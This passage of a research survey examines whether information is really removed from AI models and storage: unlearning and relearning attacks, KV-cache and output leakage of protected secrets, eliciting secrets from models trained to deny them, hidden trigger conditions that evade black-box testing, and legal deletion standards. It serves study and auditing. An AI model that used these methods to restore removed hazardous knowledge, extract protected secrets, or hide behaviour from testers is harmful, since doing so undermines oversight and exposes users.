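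The estimates are also rough. By the paper's equations, residual and unlearned knowledge should add up to the same total for every method, because the original model is the same, but for Llama the total ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. Still, residual knowledge correlated more strongly with the success of attacks that retrain the model than did a standard test of whether a text was in the training data. Across three model families, the correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 for residual knowledge and 0.39 to 0.51 for the standard test.

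The same unlearning method can produce very different results on different tests. These four results for RMU each come from a different model or dataset.

| Test | After RMU | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the right option (Dingeto) | 39% | 35% on unknown questions |
| Residual knowledge (Goel and colleagues) | 0.08 bits | 0.002 bits after retraining without the data |
| Leakage over 64 sampled answers (*Do LLMs Really Forget?*) | 96.7 | 84.3 before unlearning |
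| Accuracy on cyber weapons questions after retraining on others (Xiao and colleagues) | 54.6% | 57.6% before unlearning |

RMU looks nearly as good as never having learned the material on the first two tests, but looks like a failure on the last two. These results are compatible because RMU directly scrambles the activations that simple probes use. This can defeat the probes while leaving the facts in the weights, where retraining can make them accessible again. Methods that disrupt activations will therefore tend to score better in an audit that uses only simple probes.

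Suppression can also reveal what developers were trying to hide. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that unusual refusals can give away the forgotten topics.

### Watching a small network relearn

In a large model, nobody can point to the weights that hold a fact. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough to inspect. Each network has two layers and learns a set of simple rules, such as "answer yes if inputs 3, 7, 9 and 12 are all on". It should answer yes if any of its rules applies. The pattern of weights in the first layer shows which rules the network has learned.

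The researchers removed one rule in three ways. Gradient ascent trains the network to get the rule wrong. The task vector method first strengthens the network's knowledge of the rule, then moves the original weights the same distance in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the original on examples that don't involve the rule. The researchers then retrained each network for up to 60 steps and recorded how many steps it took to detect the removed rule 80 percent of the time.

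| Removal method | Retraining on the removed rule | Retraining on all rules | Retraining on other rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 steps | 9 steps | 37 steps (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 steps | 10 steps | 14 steps (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 steps | Never | Never |

These are medians for rules that share no inputs. The last column is the most informative because examples of the other rules don't teach the removed one, so when the removed rule came back, the information must have been in the weights.

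Inspecting the weights confirmed this. Gradient ascent and the task vector method had barely changed the pattern that encoded the removed rule. Retraining then moved the weights almost entirely along the same line as unlearning had. When the network retrained on other rules after task vector removal, 99 to 100 percent of the length of the change in the removed rule's weights lay along that line, compared with the roughly 30 to 40 percent expected from a random change with rules of this size. Distillation, by contrast, produced a pattern unrelated to the original.

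It is less clear how completely distillation removed the rule. Kodama and colleagues did not retrain a network that had never seen the rule, so the 17 steps have no baseline. "Never" means only that 60 steps weren't enough at a learning rate one-fiftieth of the one used for distillation. A network with no trace of the rule might have failed in the same way.

### Moving the wanted behaviour into fresh weights

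Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, included the missing baseline. They trained a small language model (100 million parameters) on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. Their baseline had the same design but was trained only on the English. In a second experiment, they trained a model on arithmetic and tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

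The researchers first tried an ideal form of unlearning, training the full model to imitate the baseline's outputs on both the wanted and the unwanted material. They also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the baseline in the same way. All three models then behaved almost identically. But when the researchers retrained them on the unwanted material for 500 steps, the model that had originally been trained on it learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at similar rates.

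Judged by its outputs, the full model had become nearly indistinguishable from one that never learned Korean, yet its weights still made it much easier for an attacker to restore that ability. This is a problem for any definition of unlearning based only on outputs.

Developers who want to remove something usually don't have a baseline to imitate, so Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods to the full model and distilled the result into a network with random starting weights. The new network resisted retraining much better than the unlearned model, and in some cases nearly as well as the baseline. The method worked less well when the unlearning step was poor. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with 62 percent accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8 percent on the unwanted ones, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for a better method. The network distilled from the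 RMU model also relearned faster.

The data-processing inequality explains why distillation helps. The new network learns only from the old model's outputs and the text used for distillation, not from the old weights. If neither source carries any information about a fact, the new weights can't either. But a model's outputs include a probability for every possible next token, which can carry faint traces of knowledge that the model never states. In another experiment, the same team removed a model's ability to tell stories about trees and then distilled the model, and the new model was still easy to retrain to tell them. The distillation text can also contain the fact, since developers can't leave out unwanted documents if they haven't labelled their data.

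Full distillation is expensive because it trains a whole network again. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of starting afresh. It replaces the weights θ with

(1 − α) θ + α β N,

where N is random noise and β sets its scale, then trains the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. With α = 0 the weights don't change, and with α = 1 nothing is left of them. More damage takes more training to repair but makes the unwanted knowledge harder to relearn. At its strongest setting in these experiments, UNDO resisted retraining as well as the baseline did, for 60 to 80 percent of the computation needed to train one.

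### Filtering the data before training

The surest way to match the baseline, a model never trained on the unwanted material, is to filter that material out of the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes this as a safeguard for models with published weights. If the filter removes a fact and every clue to it, the result is strict erasure, and no test on the weights can recover the fact.

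Filtering prevents an attacker from getting the unwanted material from the model, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning the material later. In the arithmetic experiment of Lee and colleagues, the baseline reached about 50 percent on multiplication and division under the strongest retraining attack, even though it had never seen such problems before. An attacker who already has the material can teach it to any capable model or put it in the prompt.

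Filters also miss things. If a fact appears on a thousand web pages and a filter removes 99 percent of them, ten pages remain, and those may be enough for a large model to learn the fact. If it does, the model is not a true baseline, and a tester who treats it as one will underestimate how much other models retain.

The main practical obstacle to filtering is that somebody has to decide what to remove before training starts and then check all the data for it. The unlearning step before distillation needed labels for less than 0.01 percent of the training data. Developers who discover a problem in a finished model can still use distillation, whereas filtering would require them to retrain the model from the beginning.

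## What can be claimed about hidden context

Hidden context is information that shapes a model's behaviour without appearing in the text an observer sees. The phrase covers at least four things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

| Kind of hidden context | Example | Where the information might be |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted text | A passage that software removes after the model has read it | Internal state saved from the earlier reading |
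| Absorbed secret | A word that the model learned in training and refuses to say | The weights |
| Hidden condition | A phrase that makes the model start putting flaws in code | The weights hold the rule, and the input supplies the phrase |
| Unrecorded circumstance | The tastes of the people who rated the model's answers | Possibly nowhere in the model |

### Circumstances that nobody recorded

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues used the term "hidden context" for anything that affects such ratings but is missing from the training data.

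Suppose a company asks many people whether they prefer a short or a long answer, with one question per person, and half choose each. Half the people might always prefer short answers and the rest long ones, or everyone might have no preference and pick at random. Either way, the company gets a list of independent fair coin flips, which carries 0 bits about which explanation is true. By the data-processing inequality, a model that learns about the raters only from this list also carries 0 bits, so no probe of the model could be used to determine why the ratings were split.

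If each person answers two such questions and the company keeps each person's answers together, the explanations predict different data. People with fixed tastes make the same choice twice, while people who pick at random do so only half the time. A tester should therefore check whether the training data could have revealed the raters' circumstances before searching a model for them.

### Deleted text that survives in the cache

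A language model writes each new token using two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. Most software stores these numbers in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again, as *KV-Distill* (2025) explains. Removing a passage from the cache leaves the entries for later tokens, which the model computed while the passage was still in its context.

Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, tested how much difference this makes. They trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. Software then deletes the block's entries from the cache, and the model continues from the summaries. This usually cuts the cache's peak size by at least half, but each summary's entries were computed while the block was still in the cache.

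In one experiment, the researchers kept the text of the summaries but recomputed their cache entries without the blocks. The accuracy of the model, which was based on Qwen3-8B, fell from 66.1 percent with the original entries to 50.8 percent with the recomputed ones on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The first figure comes from 64 attempts at each problem and the second from only 8, but the gap is about 4.5 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Lost information may not account for the whole drop, because the model had trained only with summary entries computed with the block present, and the recomputed entries were also unlike those it was trained on.

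In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether they could recover a specific piece of deleted text. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block of reasoning and trained a probe to predict its digits from the cache entries of different summaries. They then tested the probe on passcodes that were not in its training data, where guessing would get 10 percent of the digits right.

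| Summary whose entries the probe reads | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Written before the passcode appeared | 10% | 10% |
| Written with the passcode's block in view | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Written one block later, with the passcode's block gone | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The later summary had no access to the passcode, but it could access the earlier summary's entries, which already carried traces of it. By Fano's inequality, a standard result, the probe's accuracy of 26.7 percent means that the entries hold at least 0.16 bits about each digit, or 0.8 of the passcode's 16.6 bits. A better probe might find more. At the fourth layer of Qwen3-8B, accuracy was only 10.8 percent, so probing only that layer would have revealed almost nothing.

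The leak seems to come from how transformers work, not from anything the models learned to do. In a small transformer trained on synthetic data, Kontonis and colleagues found a similar leak that stayed the same size throughout training and was detectable up to seven blocks away.

Recomputing the entries is a stricter kind of deletion. The new entries depend only on the prompt and the text of the summaries, so they can't carry more information about a deleted block than that text does. However, recomputing a long context is slow, and researchers are looking for faster methods. *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026), for example, covers repairing a cache after the context changes. Entries that a repair leaves unchanged may still carry traces of the old text.

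### Secrets that leak into ordinary text

Even recomputing every entry may not be enough, because text that a model writes with a secret in its context can reveal the secret without mentioning it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a random number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused direct requests for it. The researchers then asked for harmless outputs, such as a list of numbers with as many digits as the secret, and trained small language models as decoders to guess the secret from the answers. An attacker can train a decoder without seeing anyone else's conversation by giving the same commercial model made-up secrets and collecting its answers.

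With two-digit secrets, the best decoders identified every test secret for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they got the whole number right 82 percent of the time for Claude and 44 percent for Gemini, compared with 0.01 percent by guessing. These figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best results over many prompts and several decoders, but that can't explain such a large improvement over guessing.

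This probably happens because the models avoid writing the number they are protecting. Suppose a model lists two-digit numbers at random but never writes 47. After 1,000 numbers, there is only about a 0.4 percent chance that at least one other number is also missing, so a reader can identify 47 as the secret.

Several results fit this explanation. When the prompt contained other numbers of the same length, the decoder recovered the protected number but did no better than chance on the others. Stronger warnings increased leakage in Claude Opus 4.6. The decoder got 5 percent of digits right when the instruction to keep the number private was terse, below the 10 percent expected from guessing, and 64 percent when it was long and emphatic. Across the eight models, stronger avoidance was associated with more leakage, although this mostly reflects a difference between models that leaked a lot and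 models that leaked little.

Fairoze and colleagues report that Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano showed no leakage for secrets of four or more digits. But they also report getting the first digit of eight-digit secrets right more than 30 percent of the time for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, which is hard to reconcile with their claim about Grok.

A failed extraction may reveal little about a model's internal state. The unprotected numbers were in the prompt throughout, and if these models are standard transformers, their activations identify the whole prompt. Yet a decoder given only the outputs found no trace of those numbers.

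Leakage was much weaker for ordinary facts about a user, such as a health condition. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of facts from one user's profile, set it routine writing tasks and trained a classifier to tell which facts Claude had received. With false alarms limited to 2.4 percent, the classifier detected 14.0 percent of the facts. A language model that looked only for explicit mentions detected 8.2 percent.

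Stopping such leaks would require the outputs to be nearly independent of the secret, which is close to strict erasure. If the secret is a short number, a developer could train the model to write every such number equally often. Fairoze and colleagues don't know how to do the same for secrets in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the possible secrets in advance.

### Secrets absorbed in training

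A secret in the weights is available to the model in every conversation, even when the prompt contains no trace of it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared ways of extracting such secrets. They trained three kinds of model to act on a secret while denying that they had one:

- **Taboo:** the model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
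- **User gender:** the model's advice assumes that the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man), but it claims not to know the user's gender.
- **Secret side constraint:** the model follows an extra instruction, such as to reply in Polish, which the prompt contains in Base64.

The side constraint is in the prompt, written in Base64, so it is not really an absorbed secret. Base64 is a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and anyone who recognises it can decode it without a key. The researchers searched for the secret with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, because it couldn't decode Base64, so the instruction was hidden only from models too weak to decode it.

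In each trial, a small language model acted as an auditor. It received a question, the secret-keeping model's response and the results of one extraction method, then guessed the secret. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for. For the side constraint, it had five guesses, and only the closest one counted.

The most successful method was prefilling, which supplies the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A variant makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. With direct questions about the secret, these methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the user's gender and the side constraint.

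They worked much less well for the taboo word, because training had strongly suppressed it in English. The success rate rose notably when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. A tester who had tried only English might have concluded that the model had no secret word.

The researchers also tried to read the secrets from the activations. One method, the logit lens, converts the activations at a middle layer into the words the model would predict from them. Another uses sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can often interpret. Both generally helped the auditor, but less than prefilling did. A model asked directly for a secret can refuse without retrieving it, so its activations may not show the secret even though its weights contain it.

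Reading the activations looked more effective in an earlier draft of the study because the taboo models had trained on little besides their secret, which biased their activations towards it. For the final version, the researchers added at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. They also applied the same methods to the original models, which had not learned the secrets. This helped the auditor only with the side constraint, because the original model could already decode some Base64.

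These results come from models with known secrets, and a real audit would be harder. If an auditor makes an ordinary model begin its answer with "My secret is:", the model may well name a secret even if it has none. Cywiński and colleagues could tell real secrets from inventions because they knew the right answers and had trained models with opposite secrets. They also warn that a longer, more complicated training process may spread secrets more widely through the model and make them harder to find.

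### Conditions that switch a model's behaviour

Some models might behave normally in almost every conversation and differently when the input meets a hidden condition. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calls this latent context conditioning and writes the model as

f(x) = g(x, z(x)).

Here x is the input, z(x) is 1 if the input meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't, and g gives the model's behaviour. The tester can see all of x but doesn't know which inputs meet the condition.

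The formula fits every model. For instance, z(x) could be 1 whenever the input has an even number of letters, and g could ignore z. The definition is useful only if the model behaves exactly like a safe model whenever z(x) is 0, and z(x) = 1 is rarer in tests than in real use. Srivastava calls the highest possible frequency of z(x) = 1 in tests ε and its lowest possible frequency in real use δ.

If every test has a probability ε of meeting the condition, the probability that m independent tests all miss it is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−mε). To keep the chance of missing it below η, a tester can therefore run

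m = ln(1/η) / ε

tests. For a 95 percent chance of meeting the condition, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3.0. A condition that one input in a thousand meets takes 2,996 tests, and a one-in-a-million condition takes about 3 million. The tester must also recognise the bad behaviour when it appears, which may be difficult if it is a subtle flaw in a long program.

If 3 million tests find nothing, a tester can be fairly confident that fewer than one in a million inputs of the same kind set off bad behaviour. A service that handles 100 million such requests a day could still produce up to 100 cases a day. The tests are even weaker evidence about other kinds of input. An attacker who knows the right phrase can also put it in every request.

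Srivastava also calculates the minimum error in a tester's estimate of the risk. Suppose a model is either always safe or harmful in half of all real uses, and one test in a million meets the condition. After 100,000 random tests, any method of estimating the rate of harm will be off by an average of at least 11 percentage points in one of the two cases.

A cleverer tester might choose each prompt using the answers to earlier ones. To cover this case, Srivastava imagines a condition that selects inputs at random, each with probability ε. No strategy for choosing prompts then helps, and the probability that any of m prompts meets the condition is at most mε. But if real use follows a fixed pattern that doesn't depend on the condition, inputs that meet it will be just as rare in real use, on average.

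The paper's strongest separation between testing and real use involves a condition that testers almost never meet but real users always do. Srivastava calls the separation computational because someone in real use must know something about the condition that a tester couldn't work out in a feasible amount of time. Under standard but unproved cryptographic assumptions, Srivastava argues that a model can have such a condition even though no fast tester who sees only inputs and outputs can reliably tell it from a safe model.

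Testers who can only send prompts, though, are limited mainly by the number of prompts they can send, not by computing power. In Roger's thought experiment about a fact locked behind a password, a million attempts would almost certainly miss the password, however fast the tester's computer is. The password can still appear often in real use if the users know it. Computing power matters more for a tester who can study the model's weights.

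Srivastava argues that such a tester can escape these limits with a probe that detects the condition better than chance, together with samples of real use. But building this probe would normally require examples of the condition, which the tester lacks. The paper's correction for the probe's mistakes is also wrong unless half of all inputs meet the condition. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs meet it, that the model does harm on all of those and no others, and that the probe is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of input. The correction would then estimate that the model does harm in about 9 percent of the cases that meet the condition, when the true figure is 100 percent.

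### Whether ordinary models are easier to search

Srivastava's results concern the worst possible models, and the paper does not suggest that typical trained models contain hidden conditions. *Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving and colleagues, 2025) considers a condition that may arise without anyone planting it. In its setup, an AI agent behaves well in one situation but would misbehave in a related one, and it "knows" this in the sense that it would say so if it were honest. The task is to find the second situation, given the first and the model.

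Anyone can check a proposed context by running the model on it, but finding one is much harder. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^102 different prompts of 20 tokens, and deciding whether any input makes a given neural network produce a particular output is NP-hard in general. *Eliciting bad contexts* suggests using a model's activations and weights to guide the search, but says that no such approach works yet. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a benchmark for methods that modify a text to bring out a chosen behaviour.

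Nobody has established whether ordinary training produces models that are easier to search than the worst case. One reason for optimism is that strong encryption may be hard for a network to learn. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that most encryption needs large circuits. It asks whether the known results on undetectable conditions would still hold if a model's behaviour came from a small circuit that calls simpler learned functions.

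Another part of the agenda, UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, notes that one well-known method for planting an undetectable condition requires a network with special algebraic structure. It also notes that methods for hiding secret messages in a model's outputs, if strong enough to defeat any practical detector, usually need much deeper circuits than a language model has. It is therefore unclear whether a network could learn these methods or whether training would encourage it to.

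These are reasons to doubt that an ordinary model would encrypt its conditions, but an unencrypted condition could still be hard to find among 10^102 prompts. Ordinary testing would probably reveal a broad condition, such as "the user seems to be in a hurry", but might miss a narrow one, such as a particular name next to a particular date.

Searchers can also find bad outputs that reveal no hidden condition. Jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, may draw harmful text from almost any model. A reader of *Eliciting bad contexts* cites a finding that someone who can freely adjust the numbers representing a single input token can dictate about 124 tokens of output, with a 50% success rate. Harmful text dictated this way comes from the searcher rather than the model.

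### What success and failure show

If the reader could have supplied a signal itself, extracting that signal doesn't show that it was present. The usual check is to give the same reader a representation that can't contain the signal. Kontonis and colleagues used the summary written before the passcode, and Cywiński and colleagues used the original models. Control tasks serve a similar purpose for probes. A searcher who finds a prompt that produces harmful text can try the same method on a model that should have no such condition. If it works equally well there, the prompt is not evidence of anything specific to the first model.

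When no suitable baseline exists, an answer that someone can check independently may be enough. If the reader reports a ten-letter password as the model's secret and it opens a lock, the reader almost certainly didn't guess it. A vague statement about the model's goals can't be checked this way.

A failure to extract a signal is evidence only about the kinds of reader that testers tried, with the time, data and prompts they had. How strongly it suggests that the signal is absent depends on how often the method would have found the signal if it were there. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a secret, and uses a method that never gives false alarms. If the method finds 90 percent of such secrets, a failure lowers the probability of a secret to 9 percent. If it finds only 10 percent, the probability falls to 47 percent, and if it finds none, the probability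 stays at 50 percent.

Testers can estimate a method's success rate by planting secrets in models and looking for them, but the estimate may not carry over to other secrets. Prefilling found the user's gender more than 90 percent of the time but usually missed the taboo word. When a method fails, testers usually learn more by trying a different kind of method than by repeating it. For example, a relearning test can bring back facts that no prompt had recovered.

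Whether researchers can extract a signal does not show whether the model uses it. The probe found the passcode in the cache even though the model had no reason to use it for the mathematics problem. The taboo models relied on their secret word in every hint they gave, but most attempts to extract it failed. Determining whether a model uses a signal requires a test like Harding's, in which the researcher changes the signal and observes the model's behaviour.

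Fairoze and colleagues gave each model many different secret numbers. Because they chose the numbers at random, a trace of a number in the output shows that it influenced what the model wrote, even though writing the list did not require the number.

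## When standards and courts treat high cost as deletion

Organisations that have to enforce deletion usually count data as deleted once recovering it would take more effort than the people they worry about are likely to spend, even if some of it remains. The threshold depends on why the data is being deleted, so a charity giving away old phones can use a lower one than an intelligence agency.

### Three levels for wiping a disk

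*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) describes wiping as a process that makes access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort", and sets out three levels of it. NIST published the guide for US federal agencies in September 2025, replacing a 2014 version, and other organisations can use it voluntarily.

| Level | Recovery methods it has to defeat | Is the device still usable? |
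|---|---|---|
| Clear | Simple tools that work through the device's normal interface | Yes |
| Purge | State-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Potentially |
| Destroy | State-of-the-art laboratory techniques | No |

Purging and destroying therefore protect equally well against recovery but differ in whether anyone can use the device again. In a July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that a government seeking the data would have these laboratory techniques. The most capable attacker they consider thus has ample funding and today's best methods, but not unlimited computing power.

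The lowest level can leave nearly all the data in place. Resetting a basic phone may only delete the pointers that record where each file is. The phone still counts as cleared if its interface gives the user no easy way to get the files back, even though their contents are still in its memory. Some drives also have spare capacity that users can't address. If a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of memory and users can address only 900, overwriting all 900 may leave the other 124 untouched. The draft allows owners of moderately sensitive data to accept the risk that someone with enough time and skill will retrieve some of it.

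Destroying an encryption key can count as purging. If a drive has encrypted everything since it was new, its owner can erase the key in a fraction of a second and leave the encrypted data in place. As with the message masked by a stream grown from a 128-bit seed, the remaining data can determine all but 128 bits of the original. This meets the US guidelines even though it almost completely fails the test of strict erasure. The draft guidelines equate the effort of recovery with the strength of the key or the encryption method, whichever is weaker. According to BitRaser's *NIST 800 88 R2 Media Sanitization Guidelines*, a summary by a seller of wiping software, the final version requires at least 128 bits of strength.

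The draft rules out this method if the drive held sensitive data before anyone turned encryption on, because unencrypted traces may remain. The owner also has to erase every copy of the key, including backups kept elsewhere. For cloud storage, erasing the key may be the only workable method, since customers can't reach the physical disks.

After clearing or purging a drive, an organisation normally checks that the tool finished without errors and doesn't have to search the drive for leftover data. This is reasonable because engineers know what overwriting and encryption do to a disk. But developers can't assume an unlearning method worked just because it ran to completion, since retraining has often brought back facts that a model seemed to have forgotten.

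### Means reasonably likely to be used

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, meaning data from which nobody could identify the person concerned by any means "reasonably likely to be used". Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on its cost, the time it takes, the technology available and how that technology is developing. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the EU's Court of Justice excluded means that the law forbids or that would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

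The Court returned to the question in *EDPS v SRB*, which arose from the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handled it, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors who might be due compensation. It replaced their names with random codes and passed comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes to names, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them about the transfer, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found against the SRB.

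A lower court sided with the SRB in 2023, reasoning that the case depended on whether Deloitte could identify the authors. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside on 4 September 2025. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports that the Court found the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. The Court also found that the SRB's duty to inform people about who would receive their data depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the data, so the duty applied even if Deloitte could not. But it accepted that coded data can be non-personal for a recipient who has no reasonably likely way to identify anyone.

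The same file can therefore be personal data in the SRB's hands and not in Deloitte's. As with strict erasure, the answer depends on what the reader can obtain. Someone without the table linking codes to names learns nothing about a name from a random code. But the comment itself might reveal who wrote it, for instance if it describes an unusual shareholding that appears in a public register, and the legal test also covers identification by that means.

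The legal test, unlike a purely technical measure, can count a prohibition as part of the difficulty of extraction. A law or contract may stop a consulting firm from seeking the table, but someone who steals the file is unlikely to obey it. The same is true of data-use agreements that protect a hospital's X-ray embeddings.

The law may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data.

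### Can a trained model be anonymous?

The European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the EU's national privacy regulators, applied the same test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. EDPB (2024) rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous and asked regulators to decide case by case. For a model to be anonymous, two probabilities must both be "insignificant":

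- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

Both conditions take account of all means reasonably likely to be used. According to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the developer also has to supply evidence, so it can't just say that nobody has complained.

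Tests that only send prompts help assess the second condition but may provide little evidence about the first. A relearning test helps assess the first, particularly if the developer publishes the weights. Keeping the weights private prevents most people from accessing them, but the legal test also covers means available to the developer, which can retrain its own model.

The opinion doesn't give a number for "insignificant", or specify whether the number would apply to each person's risk or to the total across everyone in the training data. Suppose a model has trained on a million people's records, and an attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of extracting any particular person's. An attacker who tries everyone can expect to expose ten people. A developer could reasonably call the risk to each person insignificant while a regulator objects to the ten expected exposures.

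### Song lyrics in Munich

In November 2025, two courts had to decide whether a model's weights contain works from its training data. In Munich, the German music royalty society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports GEMA's claim that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and could repeat them almost word for word. The court had to decide whether storing lyrics in the weights and repeating them in answers both count as reproduction under copyright law, and whether an exception for text and data mining allowed either.

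The court ruled against OpenAI on 11 November. It found the lyrics to be "reproducibly contained" in the models (*GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*) and ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing them and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) explains that fixing the lyrics in the weights was already a reproduction, and repeating them in response to simple prompts was another. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, adds that the text and data mining exception covers copying to assemble training data but not the training itself. Text and data mining means analysing works by computer, and the court saw no analysis in keeping the lyrics afterwards.

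Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage stating that the probabilities of the tokens in memorised text were often close to 100 percent. This is strong evidence of memorisation, as a rough calculation shows. If a model gives each of a lyric's 200 tokens a probability of 99 percent, it will write the whole lyric exactly 13 percent of the time, and every time if it always picks the most likely token. A model that had never seen the lyric might give each correct token a probability of 25 percent, which is generous, and would then succeed about once in 10^120 attempts. A short prompt can't supply 200 tokens of lyrics, so they must come from the weights.

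The Munich court took the same approach to music in *GEMA v Suno*, reported in *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) on 31 July 2026. Suno's software generates songs from a short description. According to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the union newsletter The Freelance, the court held that the model copies the songs because people can get them back out, and compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording. Both formats discard detail to save space, but a standard program with no information about a particular song can turn its MP3 file back into recognisable music, so the song must be in the file. The comparison works for a model only when a short prompt is enough to produce the song, because a user who had to type in most of the melody would be supplying the song themselves.

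Some lawyers think the court went too far. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik argues that the court mistook an incidental effect of training for copying, stretched the meaning of "reproduction" and undermined the exception for text and data mining. Wyczik objects mainly to the legal consequences of memorisation and offers no other explanation for the lyrics in the models' output.

### Photographs in London

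The London case was about Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's model for generating images from text. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued, more narrowly, that the model was an "infringing copy". UK law forbids importing an article that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy, and the term includes an article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not claim that the model stored any of its photographs, only that making the weights would have infringed its copyright.

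The High Court dismissed this claim on 4 November 2025. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) reports the finding that the weights had never contained or stored infringing copies. The judge accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so weights could qualify in principle. But *Getty Image Loses Copyright Infringement Claim Against Stability AI* (Ropes & Gray, 2025) explains that an article stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy. By that reasoning, a memory chip that once held a pirated film is lawful after its owner deletes the film, and weights that never held a photograph are lawful however they were made.

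The weights still contained information about Getty's photographs. The court also found some trademark infringement because Stable Diffusion had put Getty watermarks on images it generated, so the model had evidently learned what the watermark looks like. The judge didn't regard having this kind of information as storing a copy of any training image.

| | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *Getty Images v Stability AI* |
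|---|---|---|
| Legal question | Does memorising or repeating lyrics reproduce them? | Is an imported model an "infringing copy"? |
| Finding about the weights | They contain the lyrics, and simple prompts bring them out | They never contained or stored the photographs |
| Notion of presence | Someone can extract the work | The weights store a copy |

Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* describes a sharp contrast between the two rulings. Some of it comes from the evidence, since the Munich court had lyrics that the models had output, while Getty did not claim that its photographs were in the weights. The two notions of presence would conflict more directly over a work that someone can extract but no one can locate in the weights. Under the Munich approach, the extraction would be good evidence of a copy, but a London judge might still ask whether the weights had stored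 the work or the model had generated something very similar from general patterns.

Both cases continued on appeal. The summary of the Munich case lists it as pending at the city's higher court. In London, the judge who had dismissed Getty's claim gave the company permission to appeal, calling the point of law "both novel and important" (The National Archives, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026. Getty argues that there can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody made an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). If the judges agree, the case will depend on how Stability AI made the weights, and what the weights contain may no longer matter.

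Courts can also avoid the question by looking only at a model's output. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable for copyright-infringing responses from its Gemini models.

### What a threshold has to specify

The main argument for a threshold is that people can meet it and check whether they have. A judge has to give a yes-or-no answer, and an office manager with fifty old laptops needs to know when to stop wiping them. A rule requiring strict erasure would often be impossible to meet or verify, while a rule that accepted anything that made data harder to recover would let a company claim it had deleted a customer's records when it had only moved them to another folder.

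To give a definite answer, a threshold needs a set of readers, a budget B and a period of T years. Let C(t) be the lowest cost at which any of those readers could recover the signal t years from now. The signal then counts as deleted if

C(t) > B for every t from 0 to T.

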